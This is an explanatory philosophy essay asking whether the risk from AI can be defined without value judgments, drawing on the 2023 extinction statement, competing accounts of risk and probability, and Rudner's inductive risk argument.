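# Can the risk from AI be described without value judgments?

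## What "risk" means and what a purely descriptive definition would be

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places this task alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Hundreds of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

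In everyday English, risk is the possibility that something undesirable will happen. Engineers and regulators often want a number for it, which they usually get by multiplying the probability of an event by how bad the event would be. The probability seems to be a matter of fact and the badness a matter of values, so it is unclear how to classify their product. In *Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2010) rejected both the view that risk is objective and determined by physical facts and the view that it is a social construction independent of those facts. He concluded that risk is "both fact-laden and value-laden".

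If "AI is a catastrophic risk" is a purely factual claim, evidence about the machines and the people who build them could in principle settle it. If the claim includes a value judgment, two people could have all the same evidence and still disagree, without either necessarily being mistaken about AI.

Most of the 2023 sentence is easy to classify as descriptive or normative. "Extinction" names an event: a species is extinct once its last member has died, whatever anyone thinks of the species. "Should be a global priority" is a claim about what governments and others have reason to do. "Risk" is much harder to classify, and the sentence uses the word in two senses. "The risk of extinction" has a size, which people can try to reduce, while the "risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" are events. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also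 compares the sizes of two risks, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement itself compares only priorities, and two dangers can deserve equal priority without being equally large, for instance if the smaller one is easier to reduce.

The organisers deliberately kept the text short. Courthouse News reported that a single sentence could unite a broad coalition of scientists who might disagree about which risks are most likely or which solutions are best. The signatories also did not have to agree on what "risk" means.

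### Five senses of the word

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, listed the five most common technical meanings and illustrated all of them with smoking:

1. Risk as an unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the major risks that smokers face.
2. Risk as the cause of such an event. Smoking is by far the most important health risk in industrialised countries.
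3. Risk as the probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%.
4. Risk as the statistical expectation value of such events, meaning their probability multiplied by a measure of their severity. The total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
5. Risk as a feature of decisions. People decide "under risk" when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and researchers know the odds of smoking-related diseases well enough for the choice to smoke to count.

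People often switch between these meanings when they talk about AI. "Risk" means a cause in "AI is an existential risk", an event in "extinction is one of the risks of AI", and a probability in "the risk is 1%". Someone who calls the risk of extinction from AI small may not disagree with someone who calls it enormous, because the first may mean a low probability and the second may mean the same probability multiplied by billions of deaths.

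The most important meaning of "risk" for technical work is an expectation value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but the word "risk" entered risk analysis with this meaning only through the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential report on nuclear power. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. The linguistic evidence cited in the encyclopedia suggests that it has had almost no effect on everyday usage. So most newspaper readers in 2023 probably understood the statement in the loose everyday sense, while a risk analyst could have read "risk" as a product of two numbers.

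A new technology usually has more than two or three possible outcomes, so the general formula is a sum. Its usual name in decision theory is expected disutility; a plainer one is expected badness:

expected badness = p₁ × b₁ + p₂ × b₂ + … + pₙ × bₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, b₁ is a number for how bad that outcome is, and so on for all n outcomes. Exactly one of the outcomes must occur, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing next year, its failure would kill 50 people, and nobody dies if it holds. If we measure badness in deaths, the expected badness is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.5 deaths. This is the average toll per dam across a very large number of such dams, not a forecast for this one. When only one outcome has any badness, as in this example, the sum reduces to Hansson's product of probability and severity.

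A value judgment might enter this formula at any of four places: the list of outcomes, the probabilities, the numbers b₁ to bₙ (the badness term), and the rule for multiplying and adding. The badness term is the most obvious place. Hansson described it as a measure of an event's "disvalue", which is openly a value word, but also observed that all the major variants of technological risk analysis replace it with some objective quantity, often the number of people killed. Depending on what the analyst uses for b, the same formula can therefore contain an evaluation or, at least on its face, contain none.

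### Descriptive, evaluative and normative

A concept is evaluative if applying it states or implies that something is good or bad, right or wrong, and descriptive if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold", "wombat" and "unequal in income" as examples of descriptive concepts, and adds "painful" as a plausible one. No neat criterion separates the two kinds. Philosophers who want a neutral way to separate them may have to settle for a long list of the terms that people generally put on the "is" side of the line between "is" and "ought", and treat all other terms as evaluative.

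The distinction between descriptive and evaluative need not match the one between fact and opinion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts a strong distinction, on which evaluations cannot state facts, with a weak one, on which "descriptive" just means "not evaluative" and evaluations may or may not state facts. A question about definitions requires only the weak distinction. Finding an evaluative concept in a definition of risk therefore does not show that risk is subjective. For example, "bad" is an evaluative word even if it is a fact that torture is bad.

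Normative claims are about what there is reason to do. Many philosophers also call evaluations "normative", but Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, gave several reasons to distinguish "bad" from "ought", and two of them bear directly on risk. The first is that badness comes in degrees, which a formula that multiplies probability by badness requires. One flood can be worse than another, but it makes little sense to call one act more forbidden than another. The second is that "bad" applies to almost anything, while "ought" mostly concerns what is at least indirectly subject to someone's will. An asteroid impact that nobody could have prevented would be bad, but it would be false that anyone ought to have prevented it. Tappolet found many inferential links between evaluative and normative concepts, but an argument from "this would be bad" to "we should stop it" has to use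 one of them.

Some concepts both describe and evaluate. If you call an act cruel, you say something about what the agent did and also condemn it. Philosophers have called such concepts thick since Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Other standard examples are "courageous", "rude" and "murder". CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a European research project in the philosophy of risk classifies "risk" as a thick concept too.

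An argument that starts from descriptive premises and ends in an evaluation needs something to connect them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Skipping intuitively over the is ought gap* (2012) offers about the simplest case there is. From the fact that someone is in pain, people infer that something bad is happening. The inference presupposes that pain is bad, and if David Hume was right, no set of plain facts entails that presupposition. Hardly anyone states it, because hardly anyone disputes it. In arguments about AI the corresponding step is the bridging premise: the evaluative premise that leads from "this event is likely" to "this would be a catastrophe". One way to write out the reasoning behind the 2023 statement is this:

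1. There is a real probability that AI will cause human extinction.
2. Human extinction would be extremely bad.
3. People have strong reason to make extremely bad events less likely, where they can do so at a tolerable cost.
4. People can make this event less likely, at a tolerable cost.
5. So mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

"Human extinction would be extremely bad" is the bridging premise. The claim about strong reasons is a different kind of bridge, which connects badness to action. The signatories signed only the conclusion, and they could have reached it for different reasons.

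Philippa Foot thought that thick concepts allow a description to entail a value judgment without any further premise. She argued in 1958 that if a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that the remark is rude, and "rude" is a criticism. The usual reply applies her reasoning to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. By that reasoning, "this is an overt sexual display" should entail "this is lewd", and hence "this is bad in a way". But a person who has no objection to sexual displays can accept the description and deny the criticism without contradiction. This reply may not be decisive, because a word can be true of something even if a person refuses to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts points out that a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to say "prune".

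Readers can use this dispute to check arguments about risk, even if nobody ever resolves it. If an argument's premises include only probabilities and casualties but its conclusion contains the word "catastrophe", the writer is either using the word as a neutral label for a certain number of deaths or has made a value judgment about those deaths. In the second case, a reader can ask the writer to state that judgment as a premise.

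### A test for definitions

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls a definition "purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts". Greaves was writing about catastrophes in which humanity loses most of the value of its future, but the test works just as well for risk. Because the test concerns concepts rather than words, replacing "bad thing" with "adverse outcome" or "harm" doesn't make a definition descriptive. Those terms sound more technical but imply much the same.

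"The probability that an AI system causes at least a million deaths within ten years" and "the expected number of deaths" are purely descriptive. "Probability multiplied by disvalue" is not, because "disvalue" is evaluative. Hansson's phrase "unwanted event" is a harder case. Saying that people do not want something describes their psychology, so "unwanted" is closer to "painful" than to "bad". "Undesirable", the word in Hansson's account of everyday usage, suggests that they are right not to want it. Greaves counts "premature extinction" as purely descriptive, which is correct if "premature" means earlier than the laws of thermodynamics would eventually force extinction, but not if it means too early.

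Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two researchers on existential risk, suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might suit scientific settings that discourage evaluative language, and might be easier for people with different values to share. Greaves was not persuaded. Scientists can study particular events, such as an AI system permanently locking in one political order, under plain descriptive names and leave the word "catastrophe" evaluative. A descriptive definition also moves the disagreement from which events count as catastrophes to how bad catastrophes are, and Greaves sees no clear winner between the two. But a descriptive definition is arguably better for estimating probabilities, since two forecasters can compare their estimates only if both are estimating the same event.

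People often object that even a definition that passes Greaves's test must have values in it somewhere. They may mean that the definition contains an evaluative concept, which the test addresses. They may instead mean that values guided whoever chose the definition, or that calling something a risk gives people a reason to act. Answering one of these objections does not settle the others.

Choosing a definition of risk involves a value judgment, even if applying the definition does not. Legislators who set a blood alcohol limit for drivers weigh lives against liberty, and legislators with other priorities would set a different limit, but a chemist can test whether a driver is over the limit without weighing either. Similarly, an analyst who measures risk by deaths has chosen to leave out injuries, lost years of life and the fate of other species. By number of deaths, a disease that kills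 a hundred people in their nineties is worse than one that kills sixty children, but the second disease is worse if the analyst counts lost years of life. Greaves explains that people rely on their own beliefs about which cases matter when they replace evaluative words with descriptive ones, so someone with other beliefs will see a wider gap between the old definition and the new.

*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* states, "Whoever controls the definition of risk controls the rational solution". That is often true, and a good reason to ask who chose the measure. The paper also calls risk assessment "inherently subjective". This is a much stronger claim, and the choice of definition alone cannot support it, because once analysts agree to count deaths, the number of deaths does not depend on why they agreed.

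Williams wrote that when a thick concept applies, this "often provides someone with a reason for action", but it doesn't always. Nobody has a reason to fight even a severe danger if no effort could reduce it. Purely descriptive statements can also give people reasons to act. "The building is on fire" contains no evaluative concept, but it gives everyone inside a strong reason to leave, since they do not want to burn. So the fact that warnings about risk move people is no evidence that the definition of risk is evaluative.

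### An invented case with four outcomes

A simple example helps distinguish the components of the formula. Developers deploy an AI system in a world of 8 billion people, and exactly one of four outcomes follows. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing goes wrong | 95% |
| B | An accident kills one million people, and the world recovers | 3% |
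| C | Humans permanently lose control of collective decisions but live on in comfort | 1% |
| D | Everyone dies | 1% |

Outcome C is an example of what writers on AI call disempowerment, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape its future. C and D are equally probable, so if they contribute differently to expected badness, the difference must come from how bad each outcome is.

These descriptions do not all pass Greaves's test. "Wrong" is evaluative, "accident" suggests that something should not have happened, and "comfort" suggests some approval. All three words can be replaced. In A, the system kills nobody and humans keep control of their collective decisions. In B, the system does something its developers did not intend, one million people die, and population and production later return to their earlier levels. In C, people keep ample food, housing and medicine and never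 again control what they do collectively. D needs no change.

Four of Hansson's five senses already apply to the case. B and D are risks in the sense of unwanted events, and so is C if people do not want it. The deployment is a risk in the sense of a cause of such events. The risk of extinction, as a probability, is 1%. Because the developers have all four probabilities, they are deciding "under risk", which Hansson thinks almost never happens outside textbook cases with fair dice and coins. The remaining sense, expectation value, does not yet apply because the table has no column for how bad each outcome is. A count of deaths would fill that column, but C would then get a zero, just as A would.

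## Whether an event has to be bad to count as a risk

The most likely outcome of the hypothetical deployment is A, in which the AI system kills nobody and humans keep control of their collective decisions. A has a 95% probability, but hardly anyone would call this a 95% risk. The obvious explanation is that A isn't bad. If that explanation is right, badness is part of what "risk" means, and the developers make a value judgment when they call the 1% probability of extinction a risk.

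An event's badness could determine whether it counts as a risk at all. It could also affect how large the risk is, so that the worse of two equally probable events is the greater risk. These claims are independent. Some philosophers hold that only bad or unwanted events are risks, but measure the size of a risk without considering how bad the event is.

### Three measures of how easily something could happen

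Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) compare three accounts of risk in *Varieties of Risk*, using events of equal severity so that only the chance of each event could make a difference. They attach risk to propositions (statements that can be true or false), such as "the plane will crash" or "this wall contains asbestos".

The probabilistic account, which they treat as orthodox, holds that a proposition is riskier the more probable it is given the evidence. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard rejected this in 2015 and proposed the modal account. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is close if little about the actual world would have to change to produce it. Pritchard's account holds that the risk of an event depends on how close the closest world is in which it happens.

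Ebert and colleagues added the normic account, which ranks worlds by how normal they are. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation. A car that won't start needs one, such as a dead battery, but the winning numbers in a fair lottery don't, however improbable they were, because some numbers had to come up. An event's risk depends on the most normal world in which it happens. The more normal that world is, the higher the risk.

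Pritchard's main case against the probabilistic account involves a bomb hidden in a populated area. Bomb 1 explodes if six particular numbers come up in the next lottery draw, at odds of 14 million to one. Bomb 2 explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a full sentence of Polish in her next speech. Pritchard stipulated that the odds are the same for both bombs. Ebert and colleagues added Bomb 3, which depends on a bigger lottery with odds of about a billion to one.

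They also described someone who is about to drill into the wall of an Australian house from the 1970s, which may contain asbestos. O’Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, gave this person a neighbour who has the same evidence about a similar wall, and supposed that only one of the two walls contains asbestos. The three accounts disagree about these cases:

| Which is riskier? | Probabilistic | Modal | Normic |
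|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb 1 or Bomb 2 | Equal | Bomb 1 | Bomb 1 |
| Bomb 1 or Bomb 3 | Bomb 1 | Equal | Equal |
| The wall with asbestos or the wall without | Equal | The wall with asbestos | Equal |

Bomb 1 would go off if a few balls fell differently, which would need no special explanation, whereas Bomb 2 would go off only if three bizarre events happened. But Bomb 3 also requires only that six balls fall in a certain way, so on the modal and normic accounts it is as risky as Bomb 1, even though it is much less likely to go off. As for the walls, no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so on the modal account anything that is actually true has the highest possible risk.

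This makes the modal account hard to use. The person with the drill can't judge the risk of asbestos to be low without first judging that there is no asbestos, which is what they are unsure about. According to O'Sullivan and Mace, Pritchard replied that the actual risk depends on the wall, while a reasonable assessment of it depends on the evidence. They did not think this helps, because evidence that would make it reasonable to call the risk low would also have to make it reasonable to deny that there is any asbestos.

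The verdict on Bomb 1 and Bomb 2 is less secure than Pritchard supposed. Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people in the UK. The most common preference was to face Bomb 2, but a majority judged the two risks equal, and about one in three thought Bomb 1 riskier. Some people may also doubt the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a football result like the one in Bomb 2. If all three events are that unlikely and independent, the odds against Bomb 2 are 125 billion to one, and Bomb 2 is the smaller risk on the probabilistic account too. Ebert and colleagues concluded that "risk" has at least two legitimate meanings, one probabilistic and one normic.

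*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* objects to the modal account on the grounds that a radically changed world is distant by definition, so scenarios in which AI threatens humanity's existence would automatically be low risks. This seems to misunderstand closeness. A bomb that kills many people also changes the world a great deal, but Pritchard counts the explosion in Bomb 1 as close because so little has to change to trigger it. On the modal account, the risk of an AI disaster likewise depends on how much would have to change to bring it about.

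The same paper makes a better argument about decisions that also applies to the bombs. Suppose the two bombs are equally likely to go off, but Bomb 2 would kill slightly more people. If closeness or normality affects the size of a risk enough, Bomb 2 could still be the smaller risk. Someone who always avoided the greater risk would then choose Bomb 2, and over many such choices more people would die.

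None of the three measures mentions badness, although "normal" might contain a hidden value judgment. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* suggests that people may be able to tell what is normal only relative to some set of norms. O'Sullivan and Mace answer that the evidence alone determines whether an event would need a special explanation, even if nobody wants one. If they are right, the normic measure is as descriptive as probability.

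But O'Sullivan and Mace also define a risk, on all three accounts, as a *disvaluable* event. They argue that the concept of risk exists because people need to make decisions that reduce disvalue when they are uncertain. That would explain why nobody speaks of a 95% risk of outcome A. But it doesn't prove that "risk" is an evaluative word, since "smoke" is descriptive even though people install smoke alarms to prevent harm.

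### The unified theory and Smith's reply

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, objected that the modal and normic accounts don't allow risks to be added together. Suppose you lose a bet if a die lands on 5 or 6, and a friend loses only if it lands on 6. You obviously run the greater risk, but a 5 is as close and as normal as a 6, so the risks are equal on both accounts. A fair coin is also a problem for the normic account. Heads and tails are both perfectly normal, so each has the highest possible risk, and "heads or tails" is no riskier than "heads".

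Ebert and colleagues had presented the failure of risks to add up as an advantage. A commuter might reason that the risk of a breakdown is low and the risk of a traffic jam is low, so the risk of being late is low. This inference is valid only if two low risks can never combine into a high one. Regulators who ignore every danger below some small threshold seem to reason the same way. Hirvelä and Paterson replied that people can ignore small risks as a practical shortcut while admitting that the risks add up.

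Their own theory combines the number of worlds in which an event happens with the closeness of those worlds. Each world gets a similarity score above 0 and up to 1, where the actual world scores 1. Then:

risk of an event = total similarity of the worlds in which it happens ÷ total similarity of all worlds

Suppose there are five worlds with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 3. An event that happens only in the two most distant worlds has a risk of (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.2. Counting all five worlds equally would give 0.4, but the risk is lower because more distant worlds have lower scores.

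Martin Smith, who helped to develop the normic account, revises it in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026). Smith arranges worlds in nested groups, starting with the most normal. The risk of a proposition is the number of groups throughout which it is true minus the number throughout which it is false. "Heads" is true in some of the most normal worlds and false in others, so it scores 0, the midpoint of the scale. If you hear drops on the window and see a soaked jacket by the door, "it is raining" scores above 0, because dry weather would need an explanation. Only a proposition that is true in every world consistent with the evidence has the highest possible risk, so the problem with the coin disappears.

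Rolling a 5, rolling a 6 and rolling either of them still all score 0, and Smith accepts this. Probability is one legitimate way to think about risk, and probabilities add up, but Smith thinks Hirvelä and Paterson come close to begging the question when they demand that risks also add up on every other way of thinking about them.

Smith also argued that the unified theory doesn't solve the problem that led people to look for alternatives to probability. In one example, someone takes a random revolver from a huge pile containing a single bullet, spins the cylinder, aims at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, the probability of death is no higher than in everyday driving, but the act seems abhorrent. Smith argued that this is because it imposes a high risk. The unified theory can't assign the act a high risk, because its scores obey the rules of probability.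 The bullet must be in exactly one of the pile's *n* chambers, and if these possibilities are equally risky, each has a risk of 1/*n*, the same as its probability.

Smith is right about the arithmetic, but the act may seem abhorrent for another reason. People drive to get somewhere, whereas nothing justifies pulling that trigger. A tiny risk imposed for no reason could be enough to make the act wrong.

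Smith's revision also reintroduces badness, because whether a score counts as "high" depends on how bad the event is, even if the score itself is purely descriptive. The victim's death now has only a middle score, the same as heads on a coin toss. Smith still calls the risk high because death is so bad, and points out that people would also call a 50% probability of death high.

### Whether a worse event is a greater risk

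Analysts who define risk as expected badness already assume that worse events are greater risks. Hirvelä and Paterson name Georgi Gardiner and Lara Buchak, whose decision theory allows for caution, as philosophers who agree that disutility (badness expressed as a number) makes an event riskier.

Ebert and colleagues gave a counterexample. Suppose that on a flight there is a one in ten million chance that the plane will crash and kill everyone, and a one in ten chance that you will sit next to an irritating person. If dying is more than a million times worse than an annoying flight, the crash has the greater expected badness. But it would be "at best rather misleading" to say that there is a greater risk of the plane crashing than of sitting next to an irritating person.

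The example is convincing, but it applies only to events. Ebert and colleagues accept that severity affects how risky an *activity* or a *decision* is, and doubt only that it affects the risk of an *event*. Hirvelä and Paterson's example of the opposite intuition is that betting everything you hold dear seems riskier than betting a pair of socks. Placing a bet is a decision, so both intuitions can be right. In ordinary English, "the risk of a crash" seems to refer mainly to a probability, while whether something is "a risky bet" also depends on the stakes. People who disagree about whether disutility increases risk may partly be analysing different phrases.

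Hirvelä and Paterson leave disutility out of their main theory, partly because of the argument about the plane, but they explain how to add it. They give each world a disutility above 0 and up to 1, multiply the world's share of the risk by that number, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1 again.

This has the strange effect that making one misfortune worse can lower the risk of another. In the example with five worlds, suppose a mild misfortune happens in only one of the worlds that score 0.7, and a second misfortune happens only in the world that scores 0.5. If every world has a disutility of 0.1, the mild misfortune has a risk of about 0.23 and the second about 0.17. If the disutility of the world with the second misfortune rises to 1, the risk of that misfortune rises to about 0.67, as intended. But the risk of the mild one falls to about 0.09, although it is as likely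 and as bad as before.

Because every disutility is above 0, even a wonderful event gets a positive score. The weights therefore don't rule out good events as risks, so Hirvelä and Paterson need their separate assumption that only unwanted events can be risks.

### Whether the description and the evaluation come apart

In 2010, Hansson called risk both fact-laden and value-laden. He thought that the objective and subjective views both wrongly try to remove much of the concept's complexity. For him, the real challenge is to identify the factual and evaluative components of statements about risk and to understand how they combine. This seems to require that people can tell the components apart.

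Niklas Möller thinks that people cannot completely separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. On the traditional analysis, a thick concept is a description with an evaluation added. "Cruel" might mean "knowingly causes suffering, and is bad for that reason". Someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty could then still identify every cruel act from the description alone. In *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), Möller rejected this analysis and argued that people have to understand the two aspects as a whole. One reason someone might agree is that dentists and strict coaches also knowingly cause suffering, and it is hard to say which of them are cruel without considering what is wrong with cruelty.

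In the case of risk, the descriptive part would presumably consist of probability and harm. Möller put forward three normative aspects of risk that, on this view, no such measure can capture. The examples here are only illustrations:

- Epistemic uncertainty, or how unsure people are of their own knowledge. Engineers estimate the same probability of an accident for two reactors, but one estimate comes from decades of records and the other from an untested model. Many people would call the second reactor riskier.
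- Distributive normativity, or who bears the harm. Two factories can each expect ten injuries a year, spread across a whole city in one case and concentrated among twenty maintenance workers in the other.
- Border normativity, or which harms count. A city that compares the risks of its bridges has to decide whether to include suicides.

Möller supported this with a version of the open question argument, which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous in 1903. If "good" meant "pleasant", it would be pointless to ask whether something pleasant is good, but the question makes sense. Similarly, a person who knows that one factory has more expected injuries than another can still sensibly ask whether the first is riskier.

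The standard reply is that people could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Philosophers who give this reply often rely on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's theory that a word like "water" refers to whatever substance its use is causally connected to, even if speakers don't know the chemistry. But Möller argued that this theory, as its leading defenders in ethics interpret it, supports the conclusion that moral kinds are not natural kinds.

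Möller's examples work well against the definition of risk as expected injuries or deaths, but less well against descriptive definitions in general. An analyst could add a measure of how good the evidence is, a penalty for unequal distribution and a rule that excludes suicides, and nobody would need an evaluative concept to apply the result. Choosing the size of the penalty would take a judgment about fairness, but choosing a definition is different from applying it. The examples show only that one simple formula omits three things. To rule out every descriptive formula, Möller would have to show that each one gives the wrong result in some case, judged by what competent speakers call risky.

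If Möller is right, though, a descriptive substitute for "risk" means something different. Suppose residents ask whether a new chemical plant is riskier than the old one, and the regulator answers that the new one is expected to cause fewer deaths. That may be true and useful, but it answers a different question, and the residents could accept it and still think the new plant is riskier.

Thompson and Dean (1996), in *Competing Conceptions of Risk*, argued that stipulated definitions are generally useful only among people who already share a broad conception of risk. They described two extremes. For a probabilist, probability is essential to risk, and other features, such as whether people chose to run it, are incidental, much as colour is incidental to being an eye. For a contextualist, no single feature makes something a risk, just as no single feature, such as rules, opponents or time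 limits, makes something a game. If a regulator and residents hold views near opposite extremes, they will keep disagreeing after the regulator has defined "risk" as expected deaths.

It can still be reasonable to replace the everyday concept of risk with a different one. Ebert and colleagues mention the possibility that the everyday concept is defective because its principles conflict, in which case more consistent concepts could replace it for many purposes. Risk analysts have had little success in agreeing on a definition. O'Sullivan and Mace quote a 1996 address to the Society for Risk Analysis about a committee that spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and recommended that authors use their own definitions and explain them clearly.

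Möller's theory would not make risk a matter of opinion either. The research project that CORDIS summarised also concluded that risk cannot be reduced to descriptive concepts, but found that its evaluative aspects do not undermine its objective ones.

### "There is a risk that the patient recovers"

If a doctor told a worried family that there was a risk the patient would recover, it would sound wrong, or even sinister. Perhaps "risk" means the chance of something bad, and the doctor has misused the word. On the probabilistic account, taken literally, the statement is true whenever recovery is possible, so it must sound odd because of something speakers usually imply when they talk of risk.

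Hirvelä and Paterson's theory gives the highest possible risk to anything that is necessarily true, such as that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are ancient names for Venus). It would sound odd to say that there is a maximal risk of that. Hirvelä and Paterson suggest a similar explanation for this oddness, based on the norms of assertion, the rules about when it is appropriate to state something. The meaning of "risk" could explain it equally well, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes everyday risk as covering only what is possible but not certain.

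The suggestion in the doctor's sentence that recovery would be bad must come from the word "risk". If the sentence were odd only because of general norms of assertion, which govern when people state such facts, any other statement of the same fact should be odd too. But "there is a 30% probability that the patient recovers" is normal.

The doctor seems to presuppose that recovery would be bad, rather than assert it. Linguists define a presupposition as an implication that remains when a sentence is negated or turned into a question. "She hasn't stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke, just as "She has stopped smoking" does. Similarly, "There is no risk that the patient recovers" and "Is there any risk that the patient recovers?" both suggest that recovery would be bad. If badness were part of the assertion, one could deny the risk by pointing out that recovery would be good, but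 "There's no risk that he'll recover, because that would be wonderful" sounds like a joke.

Whether an event counts as a risk also depends on whose point of view the speaker takes. A nephew who hopes to inherit can tell a friend that there is a risk his uncle will recover. A detective who doesn't wish the uncle dead can later report that the nephew saw a risk of recovery. So the word "risk" may convey only that someone does not want the event, which is a fact about that person's psychology.

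Ahmad (2009), in *A normative account of risk*, defined risk as the chance of some harm, and harm as whatever negatively affects something of value to someone. The nephew values the inheritance, so the uncle's recovery is a risk on this definition. Ahmad also distinguished a descriptive sense of the word, in which calling something a risk describes a potentially harmful event, from a prescriptive sense, in which it also means that someone ought to act to avoid the event. The doctor sounds sinister and not just confused because, in the prescriptive sense, the doctor is recommending that someone prevent the recovery.

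Even Ahmad's descriptive sense would fail Greaves's test for a purely descriptive definition, because it relies on the concept of harm, which Ahmad considers evaluative. Ahmad also thinks that one situation may call for different actions at once, because it can threaten several things that people value. In the invented case, someone who would gladly leave collective decisions to machines could agree that outcome C, in which people permanently lose control but live in comfort, has a probability of 1%, and still object to calling it a risk. The developers could avoid that objection by writing "probability" instead, without changing the figure.

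## Whether the probability can be stated without value judgments

Even if the developers write "probability" instead of "risk", their 1% figure may still depend on value judgments. Since the 1950s, some philosophers have argued that scientists cannot accept a result without judging how bad it would be if it were wrong. Many forecasts about AI also concern a "catastrophic" or "extremely bad" outcome, so forecasters have to decide which outcomes are that bad before they can estimate the probability of one.

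### Three meanings of "probability"

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, looks at it and hides it from you. The probability of heads could mean three things:

- The objective chance of heads is a fact about the coin. It is either the share of heads in a long series of tosses (a frequency) or the coin's physical tendency to land heads (a propensity). It was 50% before the toss. Now that the coin has landed, it is 0% or 100%.
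- The evidential probability is how strongly some body of evidence supports heads. It is 50% on your evidence, but not on your friend's.
- A personal credence is how confident someone actually is. If you have a strong hunch, yours may be 80%.

Hansson (2005) writes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that the standard models in technological risk analysis use objective probabilities. This works well for familiar products. Hansson's example is airbags, whose failure rate engineers can learn from accident statistics. The approach doesn't work for an AI takeover, in which AI systems would permanently seize control from humans, because there has never been one. Even nuclear reactors have had too few severe accidents for anyone to estimate the probability of one by counting.

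Analysts can instead divide a rare accident into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, as Joe Carlsmith did for AI takeover. Hansson objects that nobody can list every way a complex technology might fail, and that the steps may not be independent. If two safety valves each have a 1 in 500 chance of failing this year, the chance that both fail is 1 in 250,000 only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance worker could disable both. Hansson says that risk analysts suffer from "the tuxedo syndrome" when they treat decisions about new technology like bets at a roulette table, because he thinks these decisions are more like entering an unexplored jungle.

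An AI takeover might still have an objective chance, if the world now has some tendency to produce one, but nobody knows how to measure that tendency. Evidential probability is easier to apply, because evidence can support a claim about a unique event, as it does in a murder investigation. But there is no accepted rule for combining experiments on current AI systems, facts about developers' incentives and arguments about future systems into a probability of takeover.

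Evidential probability may also be normative in one respect. Many philosophers explain it as the confidence a reasonable person would have given the evidence, and "reasonable" seems to be a word about how people ought to think. The probability of rain would be normative in the same way, and neither it nor the probability of a takeover requires judging whether the event would be bad.

People can assign a personal probability to anything. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". These remarks are consistent if the 10% is roughly how confident he is, rather than the result of a method he trusts.

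A report of someone's credence is purely descriptive, since it describes a state of mind. Forecasters must mean more than this when they give a probability, presumably that the evidence supports their credence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. If each estimate only described its author's mind, the two estimates could both be true, and the two men would have nothing to argue about.

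Values can affect how people measure credences, though. If you would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is probably about 10%. This way of measuring credence assumes that a dollar is worth the same to you whether or not the event happens, which is an assumption about your values. It fails for extinction. A ticket that pays only after everyone has died is worthless, so even someone certain of extinction would pay nothing for it.

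Researchers disagree about whether these numbers should influence policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that the numbers are speculation presented as if it were quantitative. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replies that assigning probabilities to unique events can be useful, including for policy. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends additional ways to express uncertainty. None of this shows that the probabilities involve value judgments, since an estimate can be unreliable and still be purely factual, like a wild guess about the number of fish in a lake.

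### The argument from inductive risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines inductive risk as the chance of error when someone accepts or rejects a scientific statement. Richard Rudner made it the basis of a famous argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
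3. How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
4. So scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People should demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

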